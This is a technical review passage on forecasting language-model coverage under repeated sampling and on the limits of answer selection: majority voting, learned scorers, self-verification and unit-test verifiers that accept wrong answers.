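An error in the exponent can change predicted coverage substantially at large budgets. With the values that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for Pythia-160M, the formula gives 61% coverage at 10,000 attempts. Lowering the exponent by 10% reduces that to 52%, and lowering it by 1% reduces it to 60%. The synthetic data was generated to follow a power law, so this test could not show what happens when real problems don't follow one. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues found that the discretized fit consistently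 underestimated coverage at large k, though it was still more accurate than regression without the cap at 100%.

Kazdan and colleagues' own method, the beta-binomial fit, does without bins. It assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that the number of correct attempts at each problem follows a binomial distribution given that problem's rate. Averaging over the possible rates gives the probability of each count. For problem i, with s_i correct attempts out of n_i, the part that depends on α and β is

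B(α + s_i, β + n_i − s_i) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard integral that any statistics package can compute. The researcher multiplies these terms over all problems and finds the α and β that make the product largest. The forecast is then

coverage at k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

A problem with no successes in ten attempts now counts as evidence for every low success rate, weighted by how likely ten failures would be at that rate. If the fit gives α = 0.5 and β = 1, forecast coverage is 33% at one attempt, 73% at ten, 91% at 100 and 99.1% at 10,000. At large k the miss rate falls as k^(−α), so α corresponds to the exponent b in the coverage law.

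Regression would fail even on this well-behaved benchmark. A line through the miss rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts a miss rate of 1.8% at 10,000 attempts, twice the true 0.9%, because the curve hasn't reached its final slope by 10 attempts. The line was too optimistic in the two-term example and is too pessimistic here, so no fixed correction would fix both errors.

### Spending more attempts on the hardest problems

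Kazdan and colleagues also changed how the forecaster collects data. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. A problem the model solves half the time takes about two attempts to get a first success, and one it solves 1% of the time takes about 100, so most of the budget goes to hard problems.

Their analysis of sampling noise supports this. To estimate coverage at budget k as precisely as possible from a fixed total number of attempts, a researcher should give each problem attempts in proportion to

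√p × (1 − p)^(k − ½)

For a forecast at k attempts, the most informative problems to sample are those with a success rate of 1/(2k). At 1,000 attempts, these are the problems that the model solves about once in 2,000 tries, and a problem with a 50% success rate should get almost none of the sampling budget. Nobody knows the success rates in advance, so sampling the problems with the fewest successes so far is a practical substitute. This rule helps most when difficulty is spread evenly or when a few problems are much harder than the rest. If nearly all the problems are hard, it distributes attempts much as uniform sampling does.

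Under the beta-binomial model, choosing attempts according to earlier results does not bias the fit. The rule for choosing them depends only on outcomes already in the data, so the same α and β remain the best fit. Singh and Singh caution that this argument relies on the beta assumption. If the assumption is false, both the choice of attempts and the extrapolation can be wrong. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited sampling would not guarantee a correct forecast, since a beta distribution may not match the benchmark's actual success rates.

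### How large the errors were

Across the models and datasets, the beta-binomial fit with adaptive sampling came closest to the measured coverage. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the alternatives, so a typical error was about three times smaller. However, the main comparison changed both the fit and the sampling. The older methods used the same number of attempts on every problem, while the new one varied the number by problem, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the better fit.

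Kazdan and colleagues present the errors on each real dataset as charts. Singh and Singh give numbers for the beta-binomial fit on four sets of Brown and colleagues' results. They fitted the model to the success counts that shallow sampling of each problem would produce, then forecast the miss rate at 1,000 attempts. In three of the four cases, two on MATH and one on CodeContests, the forecast was 4.5% to 29% above the upper end of their 95% interval for the true miss rate. These percentages are relative to the miss rate, so the errors are smaller in percentage points of coverage.

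On GSM8K, the forecast miss rate (the share of problems still unsolved) at 1,000 attempts was too low by a factor of more than 85. The model solved one of the 127 problems only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and each of the others more than 20% of the time. A beta distribution fitted to such data puts almost no probability near a zero success rate, so it barely accounts for the hard problem. That problem has about a 27% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which makes the true miss rate about 0.2%. Few users would notice the resulting error in coverage, which is only 0.2 percentage points, but the forecast would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how many failures remain.

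Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita provide the best recent evidence on reasoning models in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026). They used records of 80 attempts per problem and fitted a mixture of up to four beta distributions to between 5 and 70 of those attempts. For comparison, they also treated each problem's observed success rate as its true rate. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for target budgets larger than the number of attempts used. These errors are for average coverage over all budgets from 1 to k, which is easier to predict than coverage at k itself.

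| Data | Observed rates at face value | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics contests from 2024 and 2025, 20 open models | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Five mathematics contests from 2025 and 2026, two open models | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 3,600 graduate-level questions, the same two models | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The mixture did better on every dataset, but by only 0.3 points on the newer contests. The large gain came on the dataset with thousands of questions. The number of questions may explain this difference, since a contest has only 30 to 53 problems, which is little evidence about the shape of a distribution. The datasets also differ in difficulty, which may contribute.

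Tironi and colleagues also gave 95% intervals for their forecasts. They used five attempts per problem to predict coverage at 60 attempts on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics contest. The intervals were 25 points wide on average and contained the measured value for all 20 models. They convey the uncertainty of forecasting from five attempts better than a single curve does, but they are too wide to tell many of the competing forecasts apart.

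The mixture could in principle fit a benchmark like the two-term example by using a separate component for the small group of hard problems. But in 95% of the fits to repeated attempts, the standard criterion for choosing the number of components gave a single component. Small samples rarely contain enough evidence of a second group, even if it would dominate the curve at larger budgets.

### Forecasting coverage before training the model

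Other work extrapolates from one model to another. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues predict the coverage of the model trained with the most compute in a series from the coverage of those trained with less. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) ask how large a model a developer should train, given that users will sample from it repeatedly.

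Their "train-to-test" laws extend the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and of training tokens D. The first version adds a term for the number of samples k:

loss = E + A/N^r + B/D^s + G/k^t

Here the loss is −log pass@k, averaged over the questions, and every letter except N, D and k is a constant to fit. In this formula, extra samples lower the loss by the same amount for every model. That is a strong simplification, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that the exponents for the Pythia models rise with model size. The second version predicts coverage from a beta distribution of success rates, whose mean and spread depend on the Chinchilla loss.

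Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and drawing k samples takes about 2Nk per token, so a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. Roberts and colleagues conclude that developers who plan to use repeated sampling should train much smaller models on much more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. To check this, they fitted both laws to 85 models and compared the forecasts with results from 21 new models trained for longer. The relative errors were 2.8% for the first law and 8.4% for the second, and both laws predicted somewhat better performance than the models achieved. At equal training and inference budgets, the best of the new models beat the best conventional ones on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for one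 with 455 million.

This check extended the amount of training data per parameter but did little to test larger sampling budgets. The inference budget allowed about 27 samples from the 37-million-parameter model and about two from the model it was compared with. It would have allowed only 200 from the smallest model in the study, which had 5 million parameters. Roberts and colleagues also calculated coverage from the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer, instead of drawing samples and grading them. No model had more than 901 million parameters or used more than 2.56 × 10¹⁹ training operations. The paper's charts extend the recommendations to 10²⁵ operations, about 390,000 times as many, but the paper did not test them at that scale.

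### Budgets and problems outside the tests

Kazdan and colleagues note that with records of 10,000 attempts, they cannot measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000, and that leading AI companies need forecasts for budgets several orders of magnitude larger. They suggest that power-law fits might work better for those companies than they did here, because the companies can draw many more samples to fit a curve. The 10,000-attempt records cover only models from 2024 or earlier. Tironi and colleagues cover newer reasoning models, but only up to 80 attempts.

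All of these fits also assume a model has the same chance of success each time it tries a problem. An agent that reads the error message from its last attempt breaks that assumption. Its success rate may rise as it learns, or fall if it gets stuck on a bad idea, and a count of successes doesn't show which. A forecaster would also need to account for the order of the attempts.

A beta distribution also can't account for problems that the model can never solve. It can put many problems close to a zero success rate, but none exactly at zero, so its forecast always climbs towards 100%. With a small α, the climb can be slow enough to look like a ceiling. If α = 0.05 and the model misses half the problems at 10,000 attempts, it is still forecast to miss about 32% at 100 million.

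Problems the model cannot solve also disrupt the adaptive sampling rule. After the model has solved each of the other problems once, the rule sends all remaining attempts to the unsolvable ones. These attempts are partly useful, because many failures are the only evidence that a problem is out of reach. On a synthetic benchmark where the model solved half the problems 30% of the time and the other half never, the rule found the true coverage faster than uniform sampling did. But Kazdan and colleagues' proof that the fit converges assumes that every problem eventually yields another success.

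In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues add an explicit share of never-solved problems to the model. They found this particularly informative on coding data with many success rates near zero. However, it is hard to decide which problems belong in that share. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a model made 128 more attempts at problems it had failed 128 times, and solved about 19% of them. More attempts per problem reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it. In the CodeContests results that Singh and Singh analysed, the model failed to solve 87 of the 140 problems in 10,000 attempts. If those problems are impossible, the miss rate at 1,000 attempts is 71.3%. If each has a small chance of success, as a standard statistical correction assumes, it is 67.8%.

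## Choosing one answer without a checker

A coverage forecast tells users what accuracy to expect only if something can recognise a correct sample when it appears. Proof checkers do this for formal proofs. Most questions have no such tool, so a system that has drawn a thousand samples must pick its answer by some other rule. Brown and colleagues tested three common ones on their mathematical word problems:

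- Majority voting returns the most common final answer.
- Best-of-N uses a reward model, which is a model trained to score the quality of answers. It scores all N samples, and the system returns the one with the highest score.
- Weighted voting adds up the reward-model scores of all the samples that share a final answer, and returns the answer with the highest total.

All three rules levelled off at around 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples on MATH, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest accuracy gain from any rule was from 40.50% to 41.41%. On 128 problems, that is about one more correct answer, while coverage gained about 20 problems. In Yang and colleagues' formula, the share of covered problems for which selection gave a correct answer fell from 49% to 42%, so even a perfect forecast of coverage would have been almost no help in predicting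 the accuracy a user received.

Best-of-N stalls because it returns the answer with the highest score, which makes it very sensitive to the scorer's worst mistakes. Suppose a reward model overrates one wrong answer, and the language model gives that answer once in 1,000 samples on average. The wrong answer has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10 samples but is practically certain to appear among 10,000. Extra samples therefore make both rare correct answers and rare overrated ones more likely to appear.

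Most of the correct samples contained sound reasoning that a better scorer could have recognized. Brown and colleagues graded the reasoning in 105 samples that had reached the right answer to GSM8K problems, and judged it sound in over 90% of them. On the five hardest problems, which the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 samples. Three of the other four came from a problem with a mistake in its answer key.

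### Where a vote ends up

As the number of independent samples grows, the law of large numbers makes each answer's share of the vote approach the probability that a single sample gives that answer, so the most probable answer eventually wins. If that answer is correct, majority voting's accuracy on the problem tends to 100%, and otherwise it tends to zero. Accuracy over a whole benchmark therefore tends to the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit, which more samples cannot raise, the "modal ceiling".

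Three made-up problems show how the limit works. The correct answer makes up 60% of samples on problem A and 30% on problem B, and no wrong answer to either problem appears more than once. On problem C, the correct answer makes up 20% of samples, one wrong answer makes up 35%, and every other wrong answer appears only once. The system breaks ties at random.

| Samples | Voting on A | Voting on B | Voting on C | Voting, average | Coverage, average |
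|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 20% | 37% | 37% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 86% | 25% | 71% | 95% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 2% | 67% | 100% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 100% |

Voting works so well on problem B because an answer can win with less than half the votes. The correct answer appears in 30% of the samples, so it easily beats wrong answers that appear once each.

Voting accuracy on Problem C rises slightly at first, then falls towards zero. The first few votes eliminate the scattered errors, which helps both of the answers that repeat. After that, the correct answer has 20% of the samples and the leading wrong answer has 35%, so drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. As a result, average voting accuracy is higher at 10 samples than at 100. A forecaster who had measured only the first two rows would have expected the curve to keep rising.

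Weighted voting could pick the right answer to problem C, but only with a good scorer. The wrong answer is 1.75 times as common as the right one, so the right one needs an average score more than 1.75 times as high to win.

How quickly the vote settles depends on how close the two leading answers are. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, bound the chance that n votes return the correct answer when a wrong one is more common:

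chance ≤ exp(−n × B), where B = −log(1 − (√q − √p)²)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer and q is the probability of the most likely wrong answer. For problem C, B is about 0.021. The bound is 12% at 100 votes, well above the actual 2%. At 1,000 votes, it is less than one in a billion. A similar bound applies when the correct answer is the most likely one, so adding votes makes the most likely answer more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong.

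### Measured ceilings and harmful votes

Bay and Yearick measured the ceiling on 500 MATH problems, drawing 256 samples for each from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Voting accuracy reached about 45% by 64 samples and barely changed after that, while coverage climbed to 88%. More than half the samples were correct on only 20% of the problems, so over half of the voting accuracy came from problems like B, where the errors are scattered. The gap between voting accuracy and coverage was smaller on the easier GSM8K, where voting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct levelled off at 87% and coverage reached 100%.

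At small budgets, much of the shortfall comes from problems where the correct answer never appears. Li and Long drew nine samples for each of the same 500 MATH problems, and the vote chose a wrong answer on 28.4% of them with GPT-4.1-mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems. In the remaining failures, it never appeared. With more samples, some of the missing answers would appear but be outvoted, which would raise coverage without improving the vote's accuracy.

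*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of harm from voting. It compared one sample with a vote over 64 samples on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses were mostly smaller than the gains.

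Those percentages overstate the harm, because a question counts as harmed even if voting only lowers the model's accuracy on it from 5% to zero. But some of the losses were large, up to 47 percentage points on one question, and the average doesn't show them.

If a system could tell which questions a vote would harm, it could answer those with a single sample. Bahuguna calculated that choosing the best number of votes for each question would give Qwen 48.6% accuracy, although part of that advantage comes from choosing and scoring on the same samples. A rule based on the obvious signal, how strongly the samples agree, scored 36.8%, practically the same as always taking 64 votes. It accepted the leading answer when at least 75% of eight trial samples agreed, and otherwise took 64 votes. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time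 and Llama's 28.6%.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), however, found that high agreement made a correct answer more likely across its tests, but was still far from reliable. It also found that voting helps on easy questions but makes no difference or does harm on hard ones.

The model's own confidence has done no better. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen preferred the option letter it wrote over the next-best letter. The median preference was at least 700 million to one even in samples that disagreed with the majority, and when samples of the same question were compared, stronger preferences did not identify the correct samples. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), a model estimated the probability that each answer was true. The quarter of answers with the highest estimates were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers.

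Agreement is more useful for saving compute. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, Li and Long stopped sampling once one answer led by three votes or they had drawn nine samples. This matched the accuracy of 17 votes per problem with 21% of the tokens. The rule works because an early lead only has to predict which answer will win the vote, whether or not that answer is correct.

### A separate limit on measuring accuracy

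Bay and Yearick also derive a limit on a different use of repeated samples, which is to estimate a model's average accuracy on a kind of problem. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two samples from the same problem, then n samples of that problem are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

samples that each come from a different problem. This effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, ten samples are worth 1.8 and ten thousand are worth 2.0. The correlation exists because problems differ in difficulty, so a model that fails a problem once will probably fail it again. In the four sets of Brown and colleagues' results that they analysed, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61. Anyone who wants a more precise estimate should therefore add problems once they have a few samples of each.

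This formula can't be used to work out how many votes are useful. On problem B, voting accuracy rises from 30% to 86% between one and ten samples and keeps rising well after extra samples stop improving the accuracy estimate. The formula also concerns accuracy across all problems of a given kind. If only the model's score on one fixed set of problems matters, more samples keep making that score more precise.

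### Better results from a learned scorer

Brown and colleagues found plateaus using modest models and a public reward model, so their results do not show that selection always plateaus. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported much larger gains for o1 on the 15-problem 2024 AIME. The model averaged 74% (11.1 problems) with one sample per problem and 83% (12.5 problems) with a vote over 64 samples. It reached 93% (13.9 problems) when "a learned scoring function" ranked 1,000 samples.

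The last step changed both the selection method and the number of samples. OpenAI did not report coverage or the result of a vote over 1,000 samples, which would have separated the two effects. The result of a vote usually stops changing long before 1,000 samples, so the scorer probably accounts for most of the final ten-point gain. Its task was also easier than that of Brown and colleagues' reward model, because o1 already got most of the problems right in a single attempt.

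Voting added far less on GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI reported 77.3% for one sample from o1 and 78.0% for a vote over 64. On the biology questions, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.4% with voting. The answer format may explain part of the difference from AIME. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can spread over many values, as they do on problem B. A GPQA question has four options, so all the errors fall on the three wrong ones.

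### Fifty submissions from thousands of programs

Programming contests make the cost of selection unusually easy to measure, because the official grader can also score all the programs that a system did not choose. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 trained further on programming could make 50 submissions per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), also from OpenAI, describes how it chose them:

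1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, the separately scored parts of a problem.
2. The system ran them on 256 generated test inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs all matched.
3. It ranked the groups using a learned score, with penalties for failing the public tests or causing errors on the generated ones.
4. It submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

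This procedure scored 213 points out of 600, compared with an average of 156 for 50 submissions chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. Selection therefore recovered only 57 of the 206 points (28%) between random choice and 10,000 submissions per problem, even though OpenAI had tuned the ranking on problems from earlier olympiads.

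The next model, OpenAI's o3, made the selection problem smaller by writing better programs. It scored 395.64 on the same contest with 50 submissions from only 1,024 samples per problem. The rule was to submit the samples that had used the most test-time compute. The paper gives no score for 50 random samples from o3, so it's unclear whether that rule helped.

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested a similar rule in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 olympiad, with 5,000 programs per subtask and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277, below the 300 for random choice. Ranking groups of matching programs by size also scored 300, and a form of majority voting over the programs' outputs scored 314.

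Their own method scored 447, enough for a gold medal. It takes one program from each group, has the model compare it with programs from ten other randomly chosen groups, and ranks the groups by wins. Unlike voting, direct comparison can find a correct program that only a few samples produced. The score kept rising with more samples, from 332 with 50 programs per subtask to 447 with 5,000. The score with unlimited submissions rose more over the same range, so a forecast based on it would have overestimated the method's score by a growing margin.

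### Models that check samples

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) used a great deal of extra compute to check and compare answers. They drew 200 samples per question from Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the same model check each one up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors and gave a verdict. The system returned the solution with the best average verdict. If the top candidates were nearly tied but had different answers, the model compared each pair 100 times.

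On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 samples gave the same wrong answer and only one was correct, so voting would choose the wrong answer. But the correct solution passed 98% of its checks, while the common wrong answer passed 36%. Across AIME problems, voting was no more accurate with 10,000 samples than with 50.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 verifiers, a mix of reward models and judge models, in a system called Weaver. Each verifier votes yes or no on every sample. Weaver estimates how reliable the verifiers are from where they agree and disagree, and gives more weight to the better ones. It needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how often samples are right.

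The table compares both methods with majority voting on the same number of samples. The last column gives the share of the gap between voting and coverage that each method closed.

| Method and test | Samples | Voting | Method | Coverage | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini self-checking, AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 200 | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% | 57% |
| Gemini self-checking, MATH (500) | 200 | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% | 20% |
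| Gemini self-checking, LiveBench Olympiad (44) | 200 | 25.0% | 22.7% | 45.5% | −11% |
| Weaver, MATH (500) | 100 | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 67% |
| Weaver, GPQA Diamond (198) | 100 | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 74% |
| Weaver, average of four benchmarks | 100 | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 79% |

The AIME result comes from four extra correct answers in a single run, so the 57% figure is very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss on the Olympiad questions to a question format that did not suit their checking procedure.

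Weaver was tested on more questions, and its results are the best evidence that selection can recover most of the gap without an oracle. How it combines the verifiers matters a lot. A simple average of ten top-ranked reward models scored 69.1% across the four benchmarks, below the 72.2% for voting. Having the generating model check its own answers scored 66.9%, below the 68.4% for a single sample. However, Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe fitting separate weights for groups of questions, sorted by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect samples. A user without an answer key would not know that ratio, so any gains that depend on it may not carry over to ordinary use.

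Both methods scaled better than voting as the number of samples grew. Weaver kept narrowing the gap to coverage in tests with up to 1,024 samples. Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions that had at least one correct sample and that voting did not already solve. On these questions, self-checking became more accurate as they added candidates. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is clearly written and therefore easier to verify.

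Weaver did worse on very hard competition problems, where only a few of the samples were correct. These problems also account for most of the growth in coverage at large budgets, so a selector may not close the same share of the gap at 10,000 samples as it does at 100.

The horizontal axis of a scaling curve should also include the compute used for checking. For one AIME question, 200 samples with 50 checks each come to about 130 million output tokens, which Zhao and colleagues priced at roughly $650. Discarding weak candidates early would cut that to about $200, and using a cheaper model for the checks would cut it to $12. Weaver's developers trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined verdict of the 33 verifiers, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy with a small fraction of the verification compute. A curve that counts only the generated samples would show all these versions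 at the same budget.

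## Checkers that accept wrong answers

When a verifier gives a plain yes or no, the system can draw samples one at a time and return the first one the verifier accepts, or nothing if the budget runs out. This procedure is called resampling, and with an oracle verifier its accuracy equals coverage. A wrong program can pass every unit test because the tests run it on a limited number of inputs, yet people often treat unit tests as an oracle.

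### A limit that more samples can't raise

Let c be the chance that a sample is right and accepted, and f the chance that it is wrong and accepted. Each attempt then ends the search with a right answer with probability c, ends it with a wrong answer with probability f, and otherwise leads to another attempt. Adding up the chances of a right answer on the first attempt, the second, and so on up to the Nth gives

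accuracy = c/(c + f) × [1 − (1 − c − f)^N]

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts anything within N attempts, and c/(c + f) is the chance that an accepted answer is right. A larger budget moves the bracket towards 1 but does not change c/(c + f), so accuracy on the problem tends to c/(c + f). Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds if the system draws all N samples and returns one of the accepted ones at random.

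On an easy problem with c = 0.6 and f = 0.01, the limit is 0.6/0.61, or 98%. On a hard problem with c = 0.01 and f = 0.03, it is 0.01/0.04, or 25%. The table shows a made-up benchmark with equal numbers of each kind and a verifier that accepts every right answer.

| Samples allowed | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Wrong share of returned answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
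| 1 | 30.5% | 2.0% | 6% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 13.4% | 20% | 54.8% |
| 100 | 61.5% | 37.7% | 38% | 81.7% |
| No limit | 61.7% | 38.3% | 38% | 100% |

The share of accepted answers that are wrong grows with the number of samples, even though the verifier is as good on the hundredth sample as on the first. The system finishes the easy problems within a few attempts, so almost all later samples go to hard problems, where three out of four accepted answers are wrong.

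At ten samples, accuracy is still within 1.5 points of coverage, so a trial at small budgets would reveal little of the shortfall at larger ones. Iyengar proves that, with a verifier like this one, the shortfall after N samples is at most N times the average f. A small f therefore guarantees a small shortfall only at small budgets, because the bound grows with N until it is too loose to be useful.

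Wrongly accepted answers are a serious problem for anyone extrapolating a coverage curve. At a budget of k samples, much of the new coverage comes from problems that the model solves about once in k attempts. The system can pick out those correct answers only if f, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, is well below 1/k on the same problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and the verifier wrongly accepts one sample in 10,000. A trial with a hundred samples would probably show no verifier errors, but about ten of every eleven answers the verifier accepts on this problem are wrong.

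### Unit tests as the verifier

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the limit on two sets of short Python tasks: HumanEval, the 164 problems OpenAI wrote to test Codex, and MBPP, a collection of simple programming exercises. The original unit tests served as the verifier. HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests for the same tasks, supplied the ground truth. A false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

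The models made at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Command Light, a weak model from Cohere, made 1,000 on HumanEval because on many tasks none of its programs passed. Stroebl and colleagues dropped tasks whose two sets of tests contradicted each other or had other faults, which left 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, less than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

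One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also rounded every number down to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the function passed. Other false positives failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Across several model families, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell almost linearly as a model's single-attempt accuracy rose. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests.

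Some weak models can therefore never match a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy by resampling. If a strong model is right on 90% of single attempts and a weak model's accepted programs are right only 85% of the time, the weak model stays behind however many times it is sampled. For several of the models, accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's single attempts. The comparison depends on the tests, though, and a stricter set would raise the weak model's limit. The limits are also uncertain for the weakest models, since nobody can estimate the accuracy of accepted programs on a task where the tests accepted none. Stroebl and colleagues give a range for these limits, counting such tasks first as all wrong and then as all right.

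### When a wrong answer has a cost

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer, but a program with a hidden bug can be much worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore also scored resampling with a penalty for false positives. A correct program earned 1 point, giving up earned 0, and a false positive lost between 0 and 8. They reshuffled each model's 200 samples 1,000 times and calculated the average score for each maximum number of attempts.

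With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted, even though sampling was free. Across the experiments, the best limit was often below ten. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts.

A simplified model they fitted to Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval shows how this happens. It treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On an easy task, an attempt is therefore correct with probability c = 0.87 and wrong but accepted with probability f = 0.03. On a hard task, c = 0.13 and f = 0.22.

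A second attempt happens only if the tests reject the first, which they do on 10% of easy tasks and 65% of hard ones. So 83% of second attempts and 97% of third attempts are at hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. The best limit is three attempts when the penalty is 0.7, two when it is 1, one when it is 2, and none when it is 10.

Without any penalty, the same numbers give an accuracy of 56% with one attempt, 71% with ten and 72% with unlimited attempts. The curve is nearly flat after ten attempts because the tests have by then accepted an answer on almost every task.

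The best number of attempts varied a lot between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the false positive rate rose slowly with the number of attempts, and many more attempts were worthwhile when penalties were low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also had no data on how much harm a false positive does in real use, so the "fewer than ten" result applies to their chosen penalties and these two benchmarks.

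### Later evidence on imperfect verifiers

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Iyengar's study is the closest thing to a replication, but it does not test current models. It reuses the HumanEval and MBPP samples and adds 80,403 contest programs that Llama-3 and Gemma models wrote for the study by Brown and colleagues. Iyengar ran each contest program against the problem's public tests, which served as the verifier, and against the problem's full set of tests.

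Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong HumanEval programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass. Out of 1,000 programs, the tests accept 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass, the tests accept 900 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so only 2% are wrong. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, probably because they are subtler, but there are far fewer of them. Anyone who changes the model therefore has to measure the verifier's error rate again.

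Iyengar also backtested forecasts that used a small number of samples per problem, 32 in the main test, to predict accuracy at budgets of up to 8,192 samples. With a simulated verifier that sometimes accepted wrong answers, a power law fitted to the small-budget accuracy missed by 7.6 points on average, because it kept rising after the true curve had flattened. A forecast based on the formula above missed by 1.9 points.

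With the real contest tests, the gap between the methods was much smaller, 2.8 points against 2.1. Those tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems, so there was less of a plateau to miss. Fitting a power law to coverage and treating the verifier as perfect gave the worst forecasts, which were off by 6 to 24 points with real verifiers.

The sampling budget doesn't affect c/(c + f), but a better verifier does. Iyengar tested whether more compute could improve the verifier, using eight language models to judge answers to 500 MATH problems. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A majority vote over nine such calls accepted 96% and 53%, and accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further calls mostly repeated the same mistakes.

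On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers. Using nine judge calls instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points at 64 samples. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested a more elaborate checker, a model that splits a written proof into ever finer parts and looks for errors in each. The share of wrong proofs it rejected rose as the parts got finer and then levelled off, so checking has scaling curves that flatten too.

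### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mathematics benchmarks usually compare only the final answer with an answer key, so a solution with wrong reasoning can pass even when the key is perfect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the solutions step by step. They used 100 problems from MATH, 90 from AIME and 100 from a harder olympiad collection, and drew up to 256 samples per problem from Llama models and specialised Qwen mathematics models.

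The readers counted a solution as a false positive if its answer was right but it contained a logical, conceptual or calculation error, or skipped an essential step. In one case, Llama-3.1-70B listed seven steps for solving an AIME problem, carried out none of them, and gave the correct answer, 245.

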